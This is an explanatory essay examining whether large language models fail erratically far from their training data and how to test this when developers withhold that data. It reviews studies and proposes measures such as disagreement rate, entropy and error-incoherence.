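# Do Large Language Models Fail Erratically Far From Their Training Data, and How to Test It Without Seeing the Data

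## The conjecture and the problem of undisclosed training data

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a given text. Products built on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. They also make mistakes that are hard to predict. A model can answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same. A common explanation is that models do well close to their training data and behave erratically far from it. This explanation is difficult to test because most leading developers do not disclose their training data.

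A good example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026: should one walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash one's car? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, gave seven models versions of this question, along with an ordinary question about walking or driving to a coffee shop. The models sensibly favoured walking to a nearby coffee shop, and favoured it less as the distance grew. For a car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Across the car wash and two similar scenarios, about filling a tank and replacing a flat tyre, those six models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly.

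Li and colleagues did not measure how far the coffee and car-wash questions are from the training data. Nobody outside the developers could have, because the developers of these models published the weights without the training text. The coffee question may be close to that text and the car-wash question far from it, since people often ask about walking to cafés but hardly anyone writes down that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

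*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) states that new items in psychological experiments require "extrapolation far beyond the training data", which is difficult for any machine learning model. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) suggests that poor extrapolation may make LLMs more prone to catastrophic errors. Testing this idea requires precise terms. The training distribution is the mix of text and tasks a model was trained on, treated as a source that could produce more examples. An input is out-of-distribution if that source would rarely or never produce it. Distance is how much an item differs from the training data on a stated measure.

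### Three claims in one

The conjecture bundles together three claims:

1. The accuracy claim: models get fewer items right as distance grows.
2. The scatter claim: as distance grows, the wrong answers become more erratic, so that repeated attempts at one item disagree with each other.
3. The causal claim: distance produces these effects, so that moving an item away from the training data, with everything else fixed, would make the model worse.

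A correlation between distance from the training data and error rate would support the accuracy claim. To test the scatter claim, a researcher needs many attempts at each item and a measure that separates inconsistent errors from the same wrong answer repeated. To test the causal claim, a researcher has to vary distance while holding constant whatever else makes an item hard.

On the car wash question, accuracy is very poor but the answers hardly vary, so poor accuracy does not imply erratic failure. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the bare question 20 times, and it failed every time. Li and colleagues found a similar regularity in the probabilities behind the answers. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured each model's preference as the difference between the log-probabilities of "walk"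 and "drive" (a log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a piece of text). In all seven models, the preference followed much the same curve as for the coffee shop, but lower by a roughly constant amount. In effect, the models responded to the distance and corrected for the car, but the correction was too small at short range. Anyone who knows the curve can therefore predict the failure.

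"Far" from the training data cannot simply mean that the model has never seen the item word for word, because models receive text that is new in this sense all the time and usually handle it well. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) checked a set of ordinary factual questions against a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Of the five-word sequences in those questions, 44.4% occurred nowhere in the corpus, including "asked king to send him".

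### What a model has trained on

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that it minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the training texts $x$ come and $\hat p$ is the model's own distribution. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the kind of text that $p$ produces. If training stopped there, "the training distribution" would just be $p$, and an outsider could get a rough idea of it by downloading a large sample of the web.

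In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, on human judgements of its replies, and on tasks whose answers a program can check. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, stress that a model's responses draw on all of these stages together. Much of the post-training data never appears on the web. Contractors write some of it, and other models or simple scripts can generate practice problems in any quantity, so the model may have practised a kind of task thousands of times even if it looks rare in public text.

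In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an older experiment in which Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues trained GPT-3 further on almost all multiplication problems up to four digits by two digits, keeping back a fifth for testing. The model became near-perfect on the problems it had trained on but did poorly on problems it had not seen. Someone who used web text to estimate how familiar the model was with these problems would have missed all of this additional training data.

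Post-training can also make a model fail on a request that web text covers well. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that was asked to explain the sorting method mergesort in ten words or less and without code, but replied at length and with code, even though explanations of mergesort are common online. The paper's method for tracing such failures to post-training examples requires the post-training data, because it attaches ten descriptive attributes to each training query and each response, then groups the query attributes into 25,000 clusters. A further sign that post-training moves a model away from the human text it started with comes from The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, which reports a large study in which post-training made models worse at mimicking people, and more so with each generation.

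Models differ in how much of this an outsider can see. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, and gives ChatGPT in a browser as an example. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights and enough code to compute the probability of any output, but its developer may still keep the training data secret. A few projects, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, release open-data models, for which the training data is also public.

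A version of the accuracy claim can be tested directly when the training data is open. *LUMOS* (2026) traces facts from a pretraining corpus to a model's answers and finds that exposure in training is central to factual reliability, a limit that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning overcame. It covers a single model family and counts exact string matches, so it can miss a fact that the corpus states in other words. Such a test can't be run on the largest proprietary models because their training data is not public. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the developers of these models typically release only a training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the data. When Ananya asked whether a given benchmark had been in such a model's training set, the researcher Erik Arakelyan replied that unless the company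 released the data, "there's no way to prove or disprove it".

### Where researchers disagree

Schröder and colleagues object to using LLMs in place of human participants in psychology. They start from the widely accepted idea in machine learning that a model should generalise to new data that resemble its training data, for instance because both come from the same source. An LLM receives every input as a sequence of tokens, so the relevant resemblance is between token sequences. There is no guarantee that good behaviour carries over to items that are similar only in meaning, still less to new tasks. They conclude that psychological experiments worth running, which are new by design, require a kind of extrapolation that nobody should expect of LLMs.

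They support this with an experiment in which models' moral ratings changed less than people's when small edits changed the meaning of a scenario. The experiment supports the whole conjecture less than it appears to. They assume that the original scenarios were close to the training data, which they could not check for closed models. Also, a rating that barely changes when the meaning does is a consistent error, not an erratic one. Their evidence for erratic failure is that different models gave different answers, but two models can disagree even if each is consistent.

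Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues agree that a model's behaviour depends above all on its training data, but they expect it to be orderly where others see it as erratic. They call the process they propose "context-directed extrapolation". Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12. The most likely continuation of "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text is surely 11, so the model is doing more than repeating its data. The examples direct it to a modified addition, and it extrapolates from what it has learned. When the relevant data are missing, or the prompt fails to call them up, the model produces fluent but false text.

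Their best illustration of the limit is Blocksworld, a set of planning puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. GPT-4 solved at most 35.6% of them. When the experimenters replaced the familiar terms with unrelated words but kept the structure the same, it solved none without a worked example and 2% with one. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, but the experimental design is clean.

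Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that such abilities are predictable and controllable. If they are right, failures far from the training data should follow a pattern, which would count against the scatter claim. But predicting those failures requires knowing the priors, and they also note that confidential training data make it hard to test models on truly novel problems. A failure that looks erratic to outsiders could therefore be predictable to the developer.

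The boldest version of the conjecture comes from Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They define a boundary and predict that performance declines smoothly inside it and collapses suddenly beyond it. A task lies beyond the boundary if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, roughly the region that one can reach by blending training examples;
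- it requires causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not encode;
- it requires information from after the training cutoff.

Kimuya and colleagues used a short circuit with diodes that clamp the voltage as their test case. They compared real measurements from this circuit with measurements generated by scripts that a GPT-5.2-class model wrote. In real data, voltage and current each carry independent noise, so Ohm's law never fits exactly, and the typical residual was about $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$ ohms. In the generated data it was about $5.3 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, which is rounding error, so the scripts had evidently computed voltage from current or current from voltage.

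That is a real failure, but it does not show a collapse at a boundary. Kimuya and colleagues reason that the circuit lies outside the convex hull because textbooks cover Ohm's law and diodes separately, and this combination with this sensor noise does not appear. They had no access to the model's training data to check. They compare only two points, a linear regime supposedly inside the boundary and a clamped regime outside it, and the clamped regime also involves harder physics. To tell a sudden collapse from a steep decline, one would want many tasks at graded distances from the training data.

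Researchers can measure novelty when they do the training themselves. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) trained two base models on descriptions of crystalline materials and measured how far the test materials lay from the training set. Of the test materials, 72.3% belonged to chemical systems absent from that set. Before this training, both base models also predicted the test materials less well, per token, than the training materials. What the base models had seen earlier is unknown, but another group could recompute the distance from the study's own training set.

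For Kalai and colleagues, distance is one entry on a list. They prove a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, meaning a model after pretraining alone:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the same model's error rate when its probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or invalid. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ count the valid and the erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Both corrections are small for facts like birthdays, which have hundreds of wrong dates for each right one. Anything that makes valid statements hard to tell from invalid ones therefore increases errors. Possible causes include distribution shift (a mismatch between training and test inputs), arbitrary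 facts with no pattern to learn, a model that represents the task badly, a problem too hard for any computer, and mistakes in the training text.

Birthdays are a difficult case for the conjecture. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, even when the test questions come from the training distribution. The wrong answers can also vary between attempts. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. A defender of the conjecture can fairly reply that the answer was rare even though the question was common, but then a measure of distance from the training data has to account for the answer as well as the wording of the question.

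### Rival explanations

Unfamiliar items tend to be unusual in other respects, and any of those could be what trips the model.

The most obvious alternative explanation for a failure is that the puzzle is hard. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared models on the same human-written puzzles and found that when GPT-6.1 failed one, Opus 5.5 also failed it 73% of the time, against a base rate of 28%. This overlap suggests that some puzzles are simply hard, but the models may also share gaps because the two companies probably train on much of the same public text.

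The length of the reasoning is harder to separate from rarity in the training data. Dziri's group found that GPT-4 and its predecessors multiplied small numbers perfectly but got hardly any four- and five-digit problems right. Long multiplications are rarer in text than short ones, and they also have more steps where a model can make a mistake. Long reasoning can also use up a model's token allowance before it finishes answering. In *Darmok* (2026), a study of crossword solving, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes kept returning to a single clue until it ran out of tokens, and lost 29 answers it had already found. Although it scored 100% on every run that returned a complete response, a table of scores alone would make it look wildly erratic.

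Tokenisation is a third candidate. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Kalai and colleagues note that models receive such a word as chunks like D/EEP/SEE/K, not as separate letters. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and counts correctly. The two models presumably had similar training data, so Kalai and colleagues think a poor fit between model and task explains more here than distribution shift does.

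Ambiguous wording can cause a sensible answer to be marked wrong, and odd scenarios are prone to it. For their set of paired questions, Li and colleagues had five people judge every version and discarded scenarios in which both actions remained acceptable. Only 100 of 141 candidates passed the full screening. Test sets without such a check will contain items on which the model is marked wrong only because it interpreted the question differently from the writer of the answer key.

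The car wash question suggests another rival explanation, that a misleading cue causes the failure. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions in which irrelevant numbers distract from an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight stayed below 30%. Because the researchers selected questions that had made a model fail, these rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. When asked about the same facts without the distracting task, the models usually produced the knowledge they had ignored, so training had evidently covered those facts. The combination of fact and distraction may still have been rare in the training data, and only measuring its distance from that data could settle this.

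### What closed models allow

Michaelov and colleagues sort scientific uses of LLMs by the inference a researcher wants to draw, and ask whether a closed or an open-weight model can support each inference. Their scheme maps fairly directly onto the three claims.

| Inference | Closed model | Open-weight model | Bearing on the conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Sufficient | Sufficient | Can show that some item produces an erratic failure |
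| Model evaluation | Only in principle | Sufficient | The accuracy and scatter claims need it |
| Interpretability from behaviour | Only in principle | Sufficient | The causal claim needs it |
| Interpretability from internal workings | Impossible | Sometimes sufficient | Could support the causal claim through the model's activations |

The table overstates how much open weights help with this conjecture. Michaelov and colleagues note that questions about the role of training data often require the data as well as the weights.

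Versioning is one of three problems behind the entries for closed models, because a product can change while its name stays the same. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions, and OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions. Tests of the scatter claim are affected most, because an unannounced update between two attempts looks exactly like inconsistency in the model. Versioning also prevents a test of the accuracy claim when the tester runs the familiar items in one month and the unfamiliar ones in another. Mixing both kinds of item in one short session removes most of that risk, but nobody will be able to repeat the session once the model is withdrawn.

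The credit assignment problem arises because a product contains more than a language model. Hidden instructions, filters, web search and the method of picking words from the model's probabilities all affect the reply. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) shows how much instructions alone can matter. With a short prompt that took it through the situation, task, action and result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the car-wash question in 100 of 100 trials. With the same steps inside a longer prompt of the kind that commercial products use, it passed between 0 and 30% of 20 trials. Filters can also cause failures. In *Darmok*, Claude Fable 5 attempted seven crosswords three times each. It was perfect on 19 of the 21 attempts and scored zero on the other two because the provider's safety filter cut it off before it wrote a word. It solved the same two puzzles on its other attempts.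 This problem most weakens the causal claim, which attributes a failure to the model's training, because the tester sees only the product. It also weakens the scatter claim whenever a filter or a sampling setting causes the inconsistency. A tester can still establish that a product as a whole is less accurate on certain items, without learning why.

The information restriction problem is that closed models return little besides text. Some interfaces give log-probabilities for the words the model chose, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives the full distribution or the internal states. Testers therefore lose the most direct ways of estimating from the model itself how familiar an item is. Because the training data is also undisclosed, they can count errors but can't measure how far each item is from that data, so they can't test even the accuracy claim directly.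 They have to use an observable proxy for the distance, and their conclusions are only as reliable as that proxy.

Hullman and colleagues, writing about simulated survey respondents, propose a strict rule for similar reasons. Researchers who want to generalise from an LLM's performance to new cases should train their own model, use one with open training data, or study only material that they can show is later than the training cutoff. Few have followed this rule. In a review of 53 studies that compared LLMs with human participants, only one had tested the models on novel scenarios. Only the third option works with a closed model, and it doesn't guarantee that the material differs much from the training data. An exam question written after the cutoff may still be nearly identical to thousands of older ones.

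## Measuring whether failures are erratic

The scatter claim predicts that repeated attempts at one item disagree more as the item gets further from the training data. People also call a model erratic when it changes its answer after someone rewords the question, fails on items that look no harder than the ones it gets right, or disagrees with other models. A model can be erratic in one of these senses and steady in another. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the bare car-wash question the same way on every run, but that failure looks erratic when compared with the harder questions it gets right.

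| Sense of "erratic" | What the tester changes | What to measure | How many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Nothing | How often two attempts disagree | About 30 per item for averages over many items, more for a verdict on one item |
| Wording sensitivity | The phrasing | Disagreement across phrasings beyond the disagreement within one phrasing | Three or more phrasings, with repeated attempts at each |
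| Patchiness | The item, within a family of similar items | Differences in success rate beyond sampling noise | Ten or so per item, over as many items as possible |
| Disagreement between models | The model | Disagreement between models beyond each model's disagreement with itself | Repeated attempts from every model |

Only run-to-run variation directly tests the claim that failures are scattered. Researchers often cite the other three as evidence for it. Schröder and colleagues, for example, point to different models giving different answers.

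### Repeating the same prompt

The simplest measure is the chance that two attempts at the same prompt disagree. If a share $p_c$ of attempts end in answer $c$, that chance is

$$D = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2.$$

A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has $D = 0.18$. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure, the share of questions on which all $N$ attempts give the same final answer. This share depends heavily on $N$, so figures are comparable only at the same $N$. For example, a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time will give it on all of ten attempts only about 60% of the time.

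Ten attempts are too few to describe a single item. If a model gives a certain answer one time in ten, ten attempts have a 65% chance of including it at least once, and 30 attempts have a 96% chance. Even with 30, the estimated share of attempts that give a particular answer has a standard error of up to nine percentage points. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took 100 attempts per question from OpenAI's o3-mini on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check how many were needed. Averages over all the questions settled at around 30 attempts, but estimates for individual questions did not necessarily settle. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore spread it over many items and draw conclusions about groups of them.

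Many testers try to remove the variation by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how freely a model samples its next token. If the model gives token $i$ the score $y_i$, it picks that token with probability

$$\frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}},$$

so as $T$ approaches zero the highest-scoring token takes all the probability and the output should never change. In practice it does change. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero, and accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15% between runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o got 88% of the questions right in at least one of ten runs but only 44% right in all ten. Its final answers agreed across all ten runs on half the questions, and its full responses never did. These are models from 2024 answering without step-by-step reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ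 today.

Identical requests can produce different outputs mostly because of how providers serve the models. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, a company, as explaining that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round, the order can change the result. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* reports the company's test on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts that all matched for the first 102 tokens. When Atil and colleagues ran the small model Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without such optimisations, the output was identical every time.

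This background variation won't necessarily cancel out when a tester compares near and far items. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that hardware effects hardly matter for tokens to which the model gives a probability near 0 or 1, but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the variation that remains at temperature zero occurs in the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability. If a model is less certain about far items, the server's noise will change its answers there more often.

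Reasoning models often have no working temperature setting, so many current models can't be run at temperature zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's interface returns an error when a request sets the temperature, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. Where temperature zero does work, it hides much of the variation in answers that the test is meant to measure. A model that puts 51% on one answer and 49% on another will nearly always give the first. Default settings, kept the same for near and far items, suit the test better.

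A varying answer is also not always a failure. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, name two innocent causes: the question may have several reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference among the answers. They wrote 175 short questions meant to exclude both, asked each model every question 20 times, and had another LLM sort the replies into positions that no single agent could hold together. They then computed the entropy of the sorted replies,

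$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of replies in group $k$. The quantity $e^H$ can be read as the number of equally common positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. The questions cover values, advice and self-description more than hard problems, so this says little about how the same models fail on unfamiliar tasks. It does show that much apparent inconsistency may come from the questions.

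### Changing the wording, the item or the model

Someone who asks a question in three wordings and gets three answers can't tell whether the wording mattered, because the model might have given three answers to one wording. Repeated attempts at each wording separate the two. Graham and colleagues did this for 20 factual questions, each in a neutral version and two versions with an irrelevant cue, such as the offer of a tip or a threat. With $G$ for the group a reply falls into and $V$ for the version of the question, the total spread splits as

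$$H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G \mid V).$$

The last term is the average spread within one version, and $I(G;V)$ is the extra spread that appears only when the versions are pooled. Wherever the total spread was large, the spread within a version was several times larger than the extra spread, so most of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt was ordinary variation between runs.

Averaging over wordings can also reveal an inconsistency that no rewording removes. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models short records, such as a fault inspection log, and asked in separate calls for the probability of an event, of each hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. These should satisfy

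$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

The model's inconsistency on that item is the gap between the two sides, in log-odds. Potash writes the gap for item $i$ in wording $k$ as $r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$, where $\mu_i$ persists across wordings and $e_{ik}$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. To estimate the average of $\mu_i^2$, he averages each item's gap over three wordings, squares the result, averages the squares over items, and subtracts $\sigma^2/3$, the noise variance left in a three-wording mean.

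GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, and similar noise, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Asking several times and averaging the answers would remove most of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's. The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference is only suggestive. Potash measured one gap per wording, so his noise term includes run-to-run variation as well as the effect of rewording.

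The same kind of subtraction works for patchiness. If a model has a 70% chance of success on every item in a family and the tester makes ten attempts at each, the observed success rates will have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so scores of 5 and 9 out of 10 on two similar items are unremarkable. Sampling noise adds about $p(1-p)/n$ to the variance between items, where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ is the number of attempts per item. Only the variance above that amount is evidence of patchiness. Because each item gives one success rate, adding items usually helps more than adding attempts.

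Disagreement between models also needs to be corrected for how often each model's own answers differ when a question is repeated. Two models that each answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time will disagree in 42% of comparisons, even though they behave identically, and two answers from the same model will differ just as often. Unless a study reports how often each model's own answers differ, disagreement between the models is weak evidence that either one fails erratically.

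### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

When the correct answer is known, a tester can also ask how much of the error comes from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues borrowed a standard tool from statistics, which splits error into bias (how far the average answer is from the truth) and variance (how much individual answers differ from that average). The version with squared error is easiest to follow. Represent the correct answer to a four-option question as a list $y$ with a 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, and each attempt as a similar list $f$. With $\bar f$ for the average over attempts,

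$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y - \bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f - f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that is variance, summed over a set of questions $q_i$:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}.$$

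Suppose the correct option is A. A model that always picks B is off by 1 on both A and B, so its error is 2. Its answer never changes, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. A model that guesses evenly among the four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average error is $\tfrac34 \times 2 = 1.5$. Its average answer is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, which gives a squared bias of $(\tfrac34)^2 + 3(\tfrac14)^2 = 0.75$. The remaining 0.75 is variance, so even pure guessing has an error-incoherence of 0.5 rather than 1.

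| Behaviour on a four-option question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Even guessing among all four | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Even guessing among the three wrong options | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Right 8 times in 9, otherwise one wrong option | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| One wrong option 8 times in 9, otherwise right | 1.78 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

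The table shows a serious problem with using this measure to test the scatter claim, because the measure can fall even when the claim is true. A model might get a familiar item right eight times in nine and guess evenly on an unfamiliar one. Its answers scatter more on the unfamiliar item, and the variance rises from 0.20 to 0.75. Yet error-incoherence falls from 0.89 to 0.50, because the total error grows by a larger factor than the variance.

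Reporting the variance alongside the ratio solves this problem. When each attempt picks a single option, the variance in the table equals $D$, the chance that two attempts disagree. Since the scatter claim is about wrong answers, a tester can also compute $D$ among the wrong attempts alone. This value is 0 for a model that always picks B and about 0.67 for one that guesses evenly among three wrong options. Computing it takes many attempts on easy items, because 30 attempts at 90% accuracy yield only about three errors. Near and far items must also offer the same number of options, since wrong answers can vary far more on an open question.

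Hägele and colleagues mostly used another version of the split, based on the logarithm of the probability that an attempt gives to the correct option. They report the same qualitative patterns with both versions, but the levels differ a great deal. Graham and colleagues ran the study's released code on invented answers to a three-option question. Guessing evenly among the options scored 0.94, a model that was right eight times in nine scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times in nine scored 0.125.

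### What the Hot Mess study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. The tasks included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, the software-repair test SWE-bench and a set of questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of worked examples before each question and sampled three answers with each set. Their variance on those two tests therefore includes both run-to-run variation and sensitivity to the choice of examples.

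Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning in every setting. Longer reasoning also went with lower accuracy, so harder questions could explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts on each GPQA question at their median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were markedly more incoherent. Larger reasoning budgets had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged.

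Error-incoherence had no consistent relationship with model size. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not.

None of this measures distance from the training data. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long models reasoned about them, but a model can reason at length about a familiar calculation or briefly about a question unlike anything in its training data. GPQA and MMLU are also public, so their questions may have been in the training data. The study provides a method for testing the scatter claim, but its results suggest that longer reasoning may increase error-incoherence even when distance stays the same.

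### Replies to the study

The first objections concerned the measure's name. RobertM (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model with very low variance and even lower bias counts as highly incoherent, although it almost never errs. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and called incoherence's relationship with model size complex, but described its link with task length as "extremely robust".

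*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* attributes the correlation between longer reasoning and more varied answers to the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one can, so any model's answers would vary more when it reasons for longer. This objection weakens the inference from the correlation to something about the models, but doesn't challenge the correlation itself.

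Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the study's raw data for open-weight models and found a deeper problem with the result on size. In the logarithmic version, whenever a model's most common answer is correct, nearly all its error on that question counts as variance, however rare the errors are. Questions that a model always gets wrong add error without adding variance, so they lower its error-incoherence. A small model has many such questions. When a larger model solves some of them, its error-incoherence can be higher even though its answers are steadier. They also recomputed the results on the hardest fifth of MMLU with four other measures, including entropy and the chance that two attempts disagree. In each of the three model families, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

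They did not repeat the analysis by reasoning length, so their criticism does not cover that result. Potash found no such link in his own experiment. His two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. But within a model, rewordings that led to longer reasoning did not lead to larger gaps. He measured whether a model's probabilities fit together, not whether its errors repeat, so both findings can be right.

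### A predictable default

Some evidence points against erratic failure on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model learns a fallback answer during fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. Some fine-tuning examples ask about things the pretrained model does not know. The model can't learn a rule that gets these right, but it can still reduce its loss with one blind guess that does best over all of them:

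$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i \in U} L(g, s_i).$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, $L$ is the loss, and $g$ can be any fixed distribution over answers. The best guess, $g^{*}$, does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on $g^{*}$ whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters by changing only the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. When those answers were spread evenly over the options A to D, the model's predictions on MMLU approached an even spread as the questions became less familiar. When half the answers were B and half were C, the predictions approached that split instead. On trivia questions, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar examples gave that answer more often as the questions became less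 familiar. A control model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers attached to random examples, and how often it gave that answer did not depend on familiarity.

Changing the rewards likewise changed how the model responded to unfamiliar questions. One version of the model earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Random guessing among four options then averages $-1.75$, compared with $-3$ for abstaining, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining carried no penalty, the model abstained on unfamiliar questions instead.

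This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar inputs produce unpredictable behaviour, since anyone who knew the fine-tuning data could have predicted the default. It is weaker evidence against the claim that answers scatter. When the default is an even spread over A to D, the spread is predictable across a set of questions, but sampled answers to any one question will still vary between attempts. A default of "I don't know" is both predictable and steady. Whether questions far from the training data produce scattered answers may therefore depend on a developer's post-training choices, which outsiders can't see.

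The experiment is limited by its model, Llama 2, which is several generations old, and by its measure of familiarity. Kang and colleagues scored a question as less familiar the worse the pretrained model did on it, which does not separate unfamiliar questions from hard ones. They also kept the test questions similar in style to the fine-tuning examples, and say that models tend to give nonsensical answers instead to questions outside the fine-tuning distribution.

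A later experiment by Graham and colleagues fits that remark. They tested versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on one narrow kind of example, such as code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked to describe itself 20 times, the insecure-code version gave five incompatible identities, while the original gave the same one every time. Most of the test questions were unlike the narrow examples, and the model seems to have switched between old and new behavior without a consistent default. In two other versions, trained on politically slanted economics answers, adding an equal number of ordinary examples restored consistency. However, the researchers did not measure how familiar the questions were. The insecure-code version also scored 16 percentage points lower than the original on a school mathematics test, so general damage may explain part of its inconsistency.

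### Patchiness in people and models

Human performance can be patchy too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 models, 42 of them open-weight. Many of the problems differed by a single word. In one pair, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup is either on the stove or on the table. Both people and models said that the soup on the stove gets warmer, but both often failed to say that the soup on the table gets colder.

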